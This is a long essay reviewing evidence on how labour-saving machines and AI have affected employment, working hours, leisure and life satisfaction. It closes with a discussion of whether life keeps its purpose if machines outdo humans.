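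Women who reached working age after the switch did much better, and were about as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been. More of them took secretarial jobs, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard, and more waited tables, which paid less. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, so Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

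The result for the later cohorts is imprecise. Automation removed operator jobs equal to about 0.7 per cent of all young women in a city, and the margin of error on their overall employment is about 0.8 percentage points either way. The data therefore can't quite rule out that most of the lost jobs were never replaced. New work was also slower to appear in manufacturing towns and during the Depression. The study's optimistic findings concern a change that affected about 2 per cent of young women's jobs and took twenty years to spread, in places where other employers were usually hiring.

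### What AI has done to jobs so far

The best study of AI's early effects comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official earnings records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers and employers about AI chatbots, then compared changes in earnings and hours between those who had adopted them and those who hadn't. Most employers in the affected occupations had adopted chatbots in some way, and workers said they were more productive. Yet the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero for both individuals and whole workplaces, and they can rule out an effect larger than 2 per cent after two years. That holds even for heavy users and for early-career jobs, where many people expected the damage to appear first.

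One reason may be that the gains were small. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the average time saved at 3 per cent, and little of that reached workers as higher pay. Employers have, however, given people new duties such as checking AI output and fitting AI into existing systems, according to the University of Chicago's summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Workers who use chatbots also tend to move into better-paid occupations, though too few do so to affect average earnings.

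These new duties look like the reinstatement effect, but the study's findings apply more to chatbots than to AI in general. A chatbot helps a worker with a task, while newer agents can carry out a long task alone, which is much closer to what the power loom did. Denmark is also small and rich, so the results may not hold for places that do routine office work for foreign companies.

### How long the gains took

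Workers gained greatly from machines in the long run, but some waited decades for higher wages. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) finds that output per worker in Britain and the United States grew throughout four centuries, but average real wages were flat from 1770 to 1840 and again after 1970. Inequality rose in both periods. A weaver who was 30 in 1806 would have been 64 before wages began to rise substantially. Allen's figures imply that by 1900 output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level and real wages were about 2.5 times theirs.

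Economists disagree about what ended the first pause. In Allen's model, investment eventually caught up with technology and wages recovered without political action. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers needed both new tasks and enough power to claim a share of the gains, through votes and unions they lacked in 1820. The timing fits both accounts, since capital, new kinds of work and workers' rights all grew in the later nineteenth century. If Allen is right, people displaced by AI mainly need support until wages recover, but if Acemoglu and Johnson are right, waiting may not be enough. Both accounts assume that employers will still need people, which may stop being true if machines can do the new tasks too.

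## Did labour-saving machines give people more leisure?

Workers can take the gains from machines as free time instead of pay, and the economist John Maynard Keynes expected them to take a great deal that way. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that people in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times better off within a century, and thought they might work only fifteen hours a week.

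### Keynes's arithmetic

The forecast is less wild than it sounds, because growth compounds. If output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year, after a century it is 1.02^100, or about 7.2, times as high. American production workers had a 48-hour week in 1929. Their successors could choose any of these combinations:

| Hours a week | Output compared with 1930 |
|---|---|
| 48 | 7.2 times |
| 40 | 6 times |
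| 26.5 | 4 times |
| 15 | 2.3 times |
| 6.6 | The same |

Keynes wanted both higher living standards and a short week, which requires faster growth than either alone. For people to be four times as well off while working fifteen hours a week, output per hour would have to rise nearly thirteenfold, or by about 2.6 per cent a year. Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, calculate that American productivity rose 5.6-fold between 1930 and 2005, or by about 2.3 per cent a year. Growth was close to the required rate, but working hours fell far less than Keynes expected.

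Keynes arrived at a fifteen-hour week because he thought people were so used to working that they would still want to do some, and that they should share out whatever work remained. The figure wasn't an estimate of how much work the economy would need. He was confident that people would want so little work because he distinguished between two kinds of need. We feel absolute needs whatever other people have, and relative needs only because satisfying them makes us superior to others. Keynes granted that relative needs may be insatiable, but expected people to satisfy the absolute ones and then turn to "non-economic purposes".

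Keynes also assumed there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. A world war began within ten years, and the world's population has since quadrupled. But output per hour grew about as he hoped, so neither explains why people kept working.

### Hours of work since 1870

People work much less than they did in the nineteenth century. Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin’*, compiled figures for fourteen countries in Europe, North America and Australia. Full-time workers averaged 3,131 hours a year in 1870. By 2000 the average for all workers was 1,627.

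| Hours a year | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,878 |
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,653 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,443 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,463 |

The figures for the years before the First World War come from workplace surveys that the US Department of Labor compiled in 1900, and they leave out farms. Those from 1950 onwards are total hours worked divided by the number of workers, including part-timers, so the spread of part-time jobs accounts for some of the later fall. In *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, Henning (2019) criticizes the researchers' method and uses New Zealand's history to challenge their doubts about legislation as a way to shorten hours.

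Ramey and Francis cover the whole American economy, farms included, and find a smaller decline. Hours per worker fell from 53 a week in 1900 to just under 38 in 2005. Factory workers had unusually long hours in 1900 but made up only a fifth of the workforce. Farm workers averaged 46 hours a week over the year because there was less to do in winter.

Starting the comparison in 1870 may also overstate how much leisure machines gave people, because people may have worked less before there were factories. The evidence for this is weak. In *The Overworked American* (1991), Juliet Schor popularized an estimate by Gregory Clark that medieval English peasants worked only about 150 days a year. Clark now thinks the number was closer to 300. Historians often get such figures by dividing a yearly income by a daily wage, which gives the wrong answer if people had other income or received part of their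 pay in food. This method also misses unpaid work such as fetching water and fuel.

Hans-Joachim Voth found better evidence for eighteenth-century London in court records, where witnesses mentioned what they had been doing when a crime took place. He concluded that working time rose considerably in the second half of the century, mainly because people stopped taking Mondays and religious festivals off. If that was true more widely, some of the decline in working hours since 1870 only restored time workers had lost during industrialization.

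### Where the hours went

Hours per worker can fall without leisure rising. If a husband cuts his hours and his wife takes a job, the average hours per worker may fall while the couple's total paid hours rise. Ramey and Francis therefore estimated how all Americans aged 14 and over, employed or not, spent their time. They took total hours of paid work from national statistics, schooling from enrolment and attendance records, and housework from diaries in which people recorded their day. They counted the remaining time as leisure.

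| Average hours a week | 1900 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Work, including unpaid work on family farms | 27.7 | 23.0 |
| School and homework | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Housework, childcare and shopping | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| Travel to work and school | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Sleep, meals and washing | 77 | 77 |
| Leisure | 36.9 | 40.6 |

Over 105 years, output per hour rose ninefold and leisure rose by 10 per cent. People aged 25 to 54 gained no leisure. Men of that age did about 13 fewer hours of paid work a week than in 1900, but women did 18 more. People over 65 gained the most, 14 hours a week, largely because they had stopped working. The row for sleep, meals and washing is an assumption, and much of the early housework data is thin.

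Longer lives added much more leisure. Ramey and Francis estimate that someone born in 2000 will have nearly 50 per cent more leisure between the age of 14 and death than someone born in 1890, almost entirely because of the extra years. Medicine may therefore have added more to people's free time than labour-saving machines did.

Aguiar and Hurst (2007) found in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* that between 1965 and 2003 leisure rose by six to nine hours a week for American men and by four to eight for women. In the working paper behind the article, they compare the gain to an extra five to ten weeks of holiday a year. But in Ramey and Francis's figures, leisure was less than an hour a week higher in 2005 than in 1960.

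Much of the disagreement is about what to call leisure. Aguiar and Hurst used several definitions and preferred one that includes sleeping, eating, gardening and all childcare. Ramey and Francis counted playing with children and reading to them as leisure, but feeding and dressing them as work. They asked whether a family could pay somebody else to do the task, whether the family had to do it to maintain its standard of living, and how much people enjoyed it, using a 1985 survey in which Americans rated activities from 0 to 10. Playing with children got 8.8, paid work 7, general childcare 6.4 and laundry 4.8.

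The enjoyment test has an awkward result, since people liked their jobs more than most of their housework. If enjoyment alone defined leisure, someone who loved their job would not need shorter hours. Ramey and Francis avoid this by counting all paid work as work, as nearly everyone does.

The surveys also changed in ways that made leisure seem to grow. Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, found that Aguiar and Hurst's data counted lunch at work as work in 1965 but as eating in 2003. A worker who took the same half-hour lunch in both years would appear to have gained half an hour of leisure a day. The early surveys also classed raking leaves as home maintenance, while the 2003 survey grouped it with gardening. After correcting for these changes and moving basic childcare out of leisure, Ramey put the gain at one to four hours for men and three to five for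 women.

Estimates of leisure also depend on how students and retired people are treated. Aguiar and Hurst left out retired people and everyone under 21, but including retired people would probably have made the gain in leisure they found even larger. Over the century as a whole, the treatment of schooling makes a large difference. Americans aged 14 to 17 did 18 fewer hours of paid work a week in 2005 than in 1900, and spent 18 more on school. Ramey and Francis credit them with about five extra hours of leisure a week, but counting school as leisure would raise that to nearly 23. In a 2006 draft that covered the whole population, including young children, Ramey and Francis had found no increase in leisure per person.

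Ramey's corrections on lunch and leaves look right to both methodologists and parents, while the childcare question is partly a matter of taste. Either way, Americans gained a few hours of leisure a week, far fewer than Keynes expected.

### The washing machine problem

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household appliances mostly didn't give housewives more free time, even though nobody paid them by the hour or set them a quota. Many inventions saved other people's labour instead. An iron stove needed less wood than an open fire, which saved work for the men who chopped it, but women still did the cooking and now made more elaborate meals. The washing machine replaced the laundress and the commercial laundry, so washing came back into the home, and families began to change their clothes more often.

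The diaries broadly support Cowan. Ramey's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* (2010) draws on nearly every American time-use study since 1912. Women of prime working age spent only about six hours a week less on housework and childcare in 1965 than in 1900, although most of the main appliances had spread by then. Their time fell by another twelve hours a week by 2005, mostly by 1975. Men's time rose from about 4 hours a week in 1900 to 17 in 2005.

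The delay suggests that owning a washing machine was not enough to reduce housework. Women cut back on housework fastest when many of them were taking jobs, and some economists think appliances helped make those jobs possible. If so, the machines did save time, but women used it for paid work. That may have made women much more independent even if it added nothing to their leisure. As Ramey and Francis point out, appliances also made housework much lighter, a benefit that doesn't show up in a count of hours.

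### Why people took goods instead of time

Economists divide the effect of a pay rise on working time into two parts. Suppose a woman works 40 hours a week at £10 an hour, and her pay doubles to £20. She could now earn her old £400 in 20 hours and, being richer, may want more time off (the income effect). But each hour off now costs her £20 instead of £10, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). Keynes implicitly predicted that the income effect would be much stronger.

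Higher wages let people afford more leisure, but they also raise the pay lost by working less. Timo Boppart and Per Krusell found in 2020 that the first effect has been only slightly stronger. Across countries and over the long run, hours have fallen by a little under half a per cent a year, and the flat American trend since the Second World War is an exception. At 0.45 per cent a year, a 48-hour week in 1930 would take nearly 260 years, until around 2190, to shrink to the fifteen hours Keynes forecast.

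Both effects depend on the wage. If machines could do a person's job for almost nothing, an hour of that person's work would earn very little, so they would lose little pay by taking the hour off. People would have plenty of free time whether they wanted it or not, and would need an income from something other than work. The American record is therefore a poor guide to a world in which machines can do everything, but a much better one to the years before that, while AI makes workers more productive without replacing them.

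A stronger income effect also fails to explain who got the extra leisure. In 1965 Americans with more and less education had about the same amount. By 2003, according to Ramey's corrected figures, men who had not finished high school had gained seven hours a week, while male college graduates had lost four, even though graduates' wages had grown faster. Some of the less educated men's leisure was probably unwanted, because these figures count unemployed men's free time as leisure.

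Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 commentary, blames inequality, arguing that the well-off seized most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. That could explain why poorly paid workers could not afford shorter hours. But the people who gained most could easily have afforded them, and they were the ones who ended up with less leisure.

#### New wants and old rivalries

Keynes's idea of relative needs helps explain why people who could afford to stop working carry on. If my neighbour and I each work to have a better house than the other, we can both get much richer without either of us feeling able to cut back. Even before 1900, Huberman and Minns found, hours were longer where wages were more unequal. They discuss two possible reasons: people try to keep up with the rich, and getting ahead pays better when the gap is wide.

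Parents compete as well. College-educated Americans began spending much more time on childcare in the 1990s. Valerie and Garey Ramey think much of the extra time went into getting children into selective colleges, through tutoring and after-school activities. In Canada, where universities differ less in prestige, educated parents did not increase their childcare time. This supports the Rameys' explanation, though the two countries differ in other ways.

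But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because absolute needs have grown too. In 1930 nobody could buy a hip replacement or a course of antibiotics, and a person who works longer to pay for treatment isn't trying to outdo anyone. Ramey suggests that medicines which prolong life may have made people value income more. Keynes seems to have imagined a fixed set of needs that a rich society could fully meet.

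New goods can also make people work less. *Cheap Thrills* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) links the worldwide fall in working hours to the falling price of recreation. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) studies American men aged 21 to 30, who since 2004 have cut their working hours more than older men or women and spent more of their free time on video games and computers. It concludes that better games made free time more attractive. AI companions and personalized entertainment could presumably do the same.

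#### Law and bargaining

Few workers can choose their hours. A factory that opens at seven needs everyone there at seven, and a day off is worth more if friends and family have it too. According to Our World in Data, one day off a week was usual from at least the 1880s until about the 1940s, when two became typical. Most workers got the weekend through employers, unions and legislation.

The timing of the fall in working hours suggests that politics played a large role. In Huberman and Minns's fourteen countries, the average working week fell by about seven hours in the 43 years before 1913, then by nine in the next sixteen. Those sixteen years included the campaign for an eight-hour day after the First World War and the founding of the International Labour Organization, which urged countries to adopt the eight-hour day. However, the sources change between 1913 and 1929, which could exaggerate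 the drop. The United States also never ratified the eight-hour agreement, yet its working week fell by ten hours.

The vote seems to have helped shorten working hours in Europe. Before 1913, hours fell faster where more men could vote, and Belgium passed a series of laws on working time after all men got the vote in 1893. British weavers had been in a much weaker position eighty years earlier. In the United States, one study that Huberman and Minns cite found that rising wages did the most to shorten the working week.

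By 2000 the average American worked 415 hours a year more than the average German worker, about ten 40-hour weeks. Holidays accounted for nearly half of this gap, since Germans had 42.5 days off and Americans 20. The economist Edward Prescott attributed the gap to European taxes, which reduce the reward for an extra hour of work, and pointed out that it barely existed in the early 1970s. Alberto Alesina and his colleagues gave more weight to unions and labour regulation.

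Huberman and Minns think both explanations start too late. In 1900, long before modern tax rates, European workers already had more than twice as many days off as workers in North America and Australia. Stronger labour movements, lower inequality and faster wage growth explain part of Europe's larger decline in working time, but some of the original difference remains unexplained. Still, Germans and Americans have used much the same machines, so the machines cannot explain why their time off differs.

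### What AI has done to working time so far

AI has saved some workers a little time, but there is little sign that they have gone home earlier. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in November 2024. Those who used generative AI said it had saved them 5.4 per cent of their working hours in the previous week, or about two hours and ten minutes of a 40-hour week. The average saving across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4 per cent. These figures rely on people's own guesses, and it is hard to know how long a task would have taken without AI.

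The Danish workers Humlum and Vestergaard studied reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but official records showed almost no change in their working hours. Most jobs have fixed hours, so a worker who finishes early usually gets another task. An hour or two a week is also too small a saving for most employers to reorganize shifts around.

Wei Jiang and colleagues found in *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025) that people in occupations more exposed to AI came to work longer and have less leisure, including after the release of ChatGPT. They used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and compared occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. The effect was stronger where AI made workers more productive or easier to monitor, and where competition let customers or employers take most of the gain. This combines the substitution effect with some added pressure from employers.

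I trust the Danish result more for chatbots because it compares people who used them with people who didn't. Jiang and colleagues measure whether AI could affect an occupation, and their data end only about a year after ChatGPT appeared, when the pandemic was still changing office work. But both findings could be right, because Danish unions negotiate standard hours for much of the workforce, while many American professionals have no fixed limit on their hours.

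Work can also become more intense without becoming longer. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees, and reported their findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Employees who used AI worked faster and took on tasks that other people used to do. They also sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, often without being asked to. One enthusiastic technology company is weak evidence about hospitals or shops, but it shows how people can fill the time a tool saves with more work when the tool makes tasks easy to start.

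Andy Spence, who writes about the future of work, argues in *The Future of Leisure* (2026) that freed time does not automatically become leisure, because online platforms compete for it and people turn hobbies into side jobs. He offers no measurements of AI's effect. Some leisure may also go unmeasured. A worker who finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour reading the news at her desk has gained free time, but her employer's records and most time diaries would still count it as work.

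## Do more money and more free time make life better?

People have taken most of the gains from machines as higher incomes and a smaller part as free time. A successful singularity would offer far more of both. To measure the benefit, researchers usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, or how they feel at the moment. The two questions can produce quite different answers. Neither question would satisfy an objective-list theorist, but the answers show whether money and time help people by their own account.

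### Money

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that in American surveys, richer people at any one time said they were happier than poorer people. Yet average happiness had hardly changed since the 1940s, although incomes had grown a great deal. Easterlin explained this pattern, now called the Easterlin paradox, by arguing that people judge their income by what others have, so they don't feel better off when everyone's income rises.

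Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in rich countries were more satisfied than people in poor ones, by about as much as the gap between rich and poor people within a country would predict. That is hard to explain if people care only about how they compare with their neighbours. They also found that satisfaction rose with income over time in several countries, though not in the United States. Easterlin answered that happiness rises and falls with the economy through booms and recessions, but that the link disappears over ten years or more.

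The comparison between countries is good evidence that relative income isn't the only thing that matters. But rich countries also tend to have better hospitals and more honest governments, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to income. The argument about trends over time is unsettled.

Both within and between countries, satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so equal percentage increases in income add about equal amounts of satisfaction. Going from $10,000 a year to $100,000 adds about as much as going from $100,000 to $1 million. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) reports that Stevenson and Wolfers's average for 113 countries was 0.38 standard deviations of satisfaction per unit of the natural logarithm of income. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are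 spread.) A tenfold rise in income is 2.3 of these units, or about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be about 1.7 points on the 0-to-10 scale in the Swedish survey that Lindqvist and colleagues used.

At the 30 per cent annual growth that some economists think AI could bring, incomes would rise tenfold in just under nine years. Average life satisfaction in Sweden would then rise from 7.2 to 8.9. Another tenfold rise in income would bring it to 10.6, which is past the top of the scale, so the relation between income and satisfaction can't continue indefinitely, at least as people use the scale now.

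#### Does happiness level off?

Money seems to do less for people's moods. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a survey that asked Americans about the previous day, and concluded that happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reached a different conclusion after prompting 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to say how they felt. Their average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income well beyond $200,000.

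Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people, at about $100,000. They suggest that money above that level does little for heartbreak, bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose even faster above $100,000. The 2010 survey did not show this because it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt a lot of enjoyment. Most people said yes, so the answers separated unhappy people from the rest but not fairly happy people from very happy ones.

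This finding, which newspapers mostly reported as proof that money buys happiness, shows that it buys rather little. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000. At that rate, a tenfold rise in income goes with a gain of about four points. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income affected happiness about as much as a weekend did, and less than a third as much as a headache.

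#### The Swedish lottery

Happiness may also lead people to earn more. Lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the money. Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. The players had won $277 million in total. They compared players only with others who had had the same chance of winning each prize.

| Outcome | Effect of winning $100,000, in standard deviations | Clearly different from zero? |
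|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.016 | No |
| Mental health | 0.013 | No |

Winning $100,000 raises life satisfaction by less than a tenth of a point on the 0-to-10 scale. But spread over 20 years, the prize is only about $6,000 a year, and the median household in the sample already had $47,000 a year. Adjusted for the size of the prize, the effect on life satisfaction is about as large as comparisons between richer and poorer people would predict, while the effects on happiness and mental health are only about a third as large. The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading, which counts against the common belief that winners soon return to their earlier level of satisfaction.

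Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't settle the argument with Easterlin, since a lottery winner becomes richer than before and also richer than the neighbours. Most winners kept working and cut their hours only modestly.

### Losing work

Lindqvist and colleagues compared the effect of a $100,000 prize with British estimates of the long-run effects of five major life events. Marriage, divorce, widowhood and having a child had effects roughly as large as the prize's, though the estimates are imprecise. Unemployment had a larger effect.

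The classic study of unemployment, published in 1933 by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Their team collected household budgets, school essays and diaries, and timed how fast people walked down the main street. About three-quarters of the 478 families had nobody in work. The men had almost unlimited free time but did less with it than before. They borrowed fewer library books, although the library had stopped charging, and many could not say how they had spent the day. Women kept busier because they still had the housework. One woman who had lost her job said she wanted the factory back, and "not only for the money".

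Jahoda later listed five things a job provides besides pay: structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. People can get each of these elsewhere, but Jahoda thought few other institutions supplied all five so reliably.

Marienthal can't show that people missed these things more than the wages, because the villagers were also desperately poor. The families who coped best had noticeably more money than those who had given up. In 2009, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined more than 300 later studies and found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people, against 16 per cent of people with jobs. Some of that difference arises because people with such problems lose jobs more often. Studies that followed people as they lost work still found harm, though generally less.

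In a study published in 2010, Andreas Knabe and colleagues interviewed employed and unemployed Germans about the previous day. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed similar activities somewhat less. But they did more pleasant things while others were at work, and over the whole day they felt about as good as people with jobs. A hedonist might conclude that unemployment did them little harm, but a desire theorist would point out that most of them wanted a job.

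#### Work or cash in a refugee camp

An experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh separated the effect of work from the effect of pay. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly divided 745 adults, by neighbourhood, into three groups. The first group got a job for eight weeks. About three days a week, they walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. They earned about 450 taka a week, or $5.30. The second group got the same money for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the third got 50 taka for the same survey.

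The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, into one index. The job raised the index by 0.21 units. The cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could easily have been chance. The job reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations, nearly as large as the difference in depression between refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not.

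The workers seemed to know that the job was good for them. When the eight weeks ended, about 70 per cent were willing to work another week without pay. When the researchers offered them 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings, to answer a short survey instead, more than half still preferred the unpaid work.

Jahoda's list explains only part of this. The researchers gave some workers a calendar of their working days, but the added structure made no difference. People who had been idle for more of the day didn't benefit more from the job, and meeting others didn't seem to explain the gain either. The clearest change was that workers, especially men, thought they were worth more to their families. Men who got only cash rated themselves slightly lower than before, though that result is imprecise. Women gained from both the job and the cash.

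The job was easy and part-time, in a place with very little else to do, so the effect would probably not be the same size in an Ohio warehouse. But the experiment does show that unemployed people can miss more than the money.

### More money or time while keeping a job

Most people who worry about AI and jobs propose giving people an income, and American researchers have tested a temporary version. The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the trial in Texas and Illinois, and Sam Altman helped to fund it. The participants were between 21 and 40 and had low incomes. For three years, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). The larger payment raised recipients' household income by about 40 per cent.

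In the January 2026 revision, people who got the larger payment worked one or two hours a week less than the comparison group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and any increase in their education was too small to detect.

The recipients' well-being improved in the first year. In the second, the improvement was smaller and no longer statistically clear, and by the end they were no happier than the comparison group. *New Research*, a list of later papers on team member Sarah Miller's website, reports that stress and food security also improved only briefly. Physical health did not improve. There was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, contrary to what many critics of such payments would expect.

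This is hard to reconcile with the lasting gains of the Swedish winners. Vivalt and colleagues think people got used to the money, but the Swedes apparently didn't. The American payments had a fixed end, and recipients spent nearly all of them, so by the third year they may have been worrying about losing the income. Swedish winners had often saved part of their prize and still had it a decade later. If that explains the difference, a permanent income could do more good than the trial suggests. Even so, the trial gives us reason not to judge any such scheme by its first year.

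#### A shorter week

The results for time look better, at least in the short run. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries. The organizations first reorganized their work, for example by cutting meetings, and then tried a four-day week for six months without cutting pay. The researchers compared these employees with 285 people at 12 companies that kept normal hours.

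Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that burnout fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5 at companies that tried a four-day week, and hardly changed at the comparison companies. HealthDay reports that people worked about five fewer hours a week on average, and that those whose hours fell more benefited more. Job satisfaction also improved a lot, mental health less, and physical health least. Better sleep and less tiredness seem to explain part of the improvement.

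The companies volunteered, and employees who hoped to keep their extra day off had a reason to report that it was going well. Fan and colleagues say they probably overestimate the effect. Still, at least some of the improvement is probably real, because people with larger cuts in hours did better. Six months is also short, given how the guaranteed income trial turned out.

#### Can people have too much free time?

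In 2021, Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield compared free time and well-being using a survey in which 21,736 Americans described what they had done in the past day. Well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day and began to fall after about five. But people with that much free time may have it because they are ill or have lost a job, and either could make them unhappy.

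So the researchers also ran experiments in which people imagined having a certain amount of free time every day for at least six months. Those who imagined seven hours expected to feel worse than those who imagined three and a half, mainly because they expected to feel unproductive. In another experiment, the difference largely disappeared when people imagined spending the seven hours on something they considered productive, such as exercise or a hobby. These experiments measured how people expect to feel, and people often guess wrongly about that. Together with the survey, they suggest that too much free time is a problem for some people, depending on what they do with it.

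Retired people have had to solve this problem. Comparing them with workers of the same age would be misleading, since illness makes many people retire early. Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov therefore used the ages at which older Americans become eligible for pensions, since eligibility leads people to retire whether or not they are ill. In 2018 they reported that retirement made people more satisfied with their lives. But retirement may also weaken memory. In 2010 Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared the United States, England and eleven other European countries, and found that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests in countries where more people of that age had retired.

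### What if nobody else had a job either?

All these people lost work, or gained money or time, in societies where most working-age adults still needed jobs. An unemployed man may be miserable because he has nothing to do, or because his neighbours think he should be working. If machines did all the work, his neighbours would be unemployed too, so the second reason might no longer apply.

There is good evidence that stigma causes much of the harm of unemployment. Using British data, Andrew Clark showed in 2003 that unemployment hurt people less, especially men, when more of the people around them were also unemployed. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in German data that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, while the satisfaction of people who retired from a job hardly changed. The main change for the unemployed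 was that they were no longer expected to work, since they gained no free time and had no job to escape.

If stigma were the whole explanation, though, people in Marienthal should have been much happier than they were, because almost everyone there was out of work. Poverty may be why they weren't, but in the refugee experiment a job did far more good than the same amount of cash. Being out of work was also normal in the camp. Only 11 per cent of the participants had worked in the previous month, so those who got only cash had little reason to feel inferior to their neighbours.

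Comparison with neighbours could have had the opposite effect, making the few people with jobs feel special, since only five people in each neighbourhood took part. But workers' sense of their standing in the community rose less than their sense of their value to their families, and it rose mostly because they felt more valuable to their families. Refugee men had also grown up expecting to provide for a family, and that expectation may matter as much as what their neighbours are doing. The evidence still seems to support a need to be useful to somebody, though not necessarily through a paid job. Whether machines would leave people any way to be useful is partly a question about purpose, which surveys can't answer.

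Retirement is the most encouraging case, since millions of people live without work and most are doing well. But retirees feel they have earned their pensions, and they can look back on a career. A 25-year-old who had never worked would have neither, so we can learn little from research on retirement about how that person would feel.

The benefits of a shorter week should largely remain if everyone gets one. A tired person sleeps better after a day off whether or not the neighbours get one too, and shared days off may be more enjoyable. But people in the four-day trials still worked four days, so the results support Keynes's fifteen-hour week much better than they support not working at all.

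If everyone became richer together, poor people would keep the most benefit from the extra money. A family that can newly afford food and medicine is better off even if every other family can afford them too. For people who are already comfortable, nobody knows how much of the measured gain comes from being richer than others. That part would disappear if everyone became ten times richer, so the 1.7 points predicted for a tenfold rise may be too high for rich countries.

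## Would life have a purpose if machines did everything better?

The refugees in Bangladesh who chose to keep working without pay seem to have wanted to be useful. Their wish suggests a simple argument against even a successful singularity. A purposeful life needs effort that makes a difference. If machines did everything better than people, no human effort would make a difference, so nobody's life would have a purpose.

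Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny either that superior machines would make human effort pointless or that purpose depends on making a difference.

### Being outdone and being unnecessary

Most people are already worse than somebody else at everything they do, and it rarely troubles them. Suppose the best doctor in a town can see 30 patients a day, and 100 people are ill. A mediocre colleague who treats some of the other 70 makes a large difference to them. If the town could copy the best doctor for the price of the electricity, the mediocre doctor would be as skilled as before but have nobody left to treat. So machines would have to be cheap and plentiful, as well as better, to make people unnecessary.

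A machine could be better at every task and still not replace people in everything that matters to them, because some of those things, such as being someone's brother, aren't tasks. Others need a particular person to do them, as when someone forgives a brother. The philosopher Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, describes asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. AI has improved enormously since then, but her point doesn't depend on how good it is.

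In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024), a philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, tries to imagine the most extreme form of the worry. He supposes that people build superintelligence safely, use it well, and reach a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains the book's main distinction. In "shallow redundancy", machines have taken everyone's job, but people still have to study to learn Greek and exercise to get fit, as even a millionaire must today. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could give them plenty to live for. In "deep redundancy", study and exercise lose their point too, because an AI edits the Greek into people's brains and tiny robots condition their muscles overnight.

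Bringing up children is a harder case. If a machine were only as good as a father at teaching and comforting his daughter, he could do both himself with a clear conscience. If it were much better, doing them himself would leave her worse off for the sake of his wish to be needed. She may want her own father's attention, but that is probably a good enough reason only for him to read her bedtime stories, not to perform her surgery. Superior machines therefore threaten human effort most where failure would hurt somebody else, and least where the effort mainly affects the person making it or somebody wants it from that person in particular.

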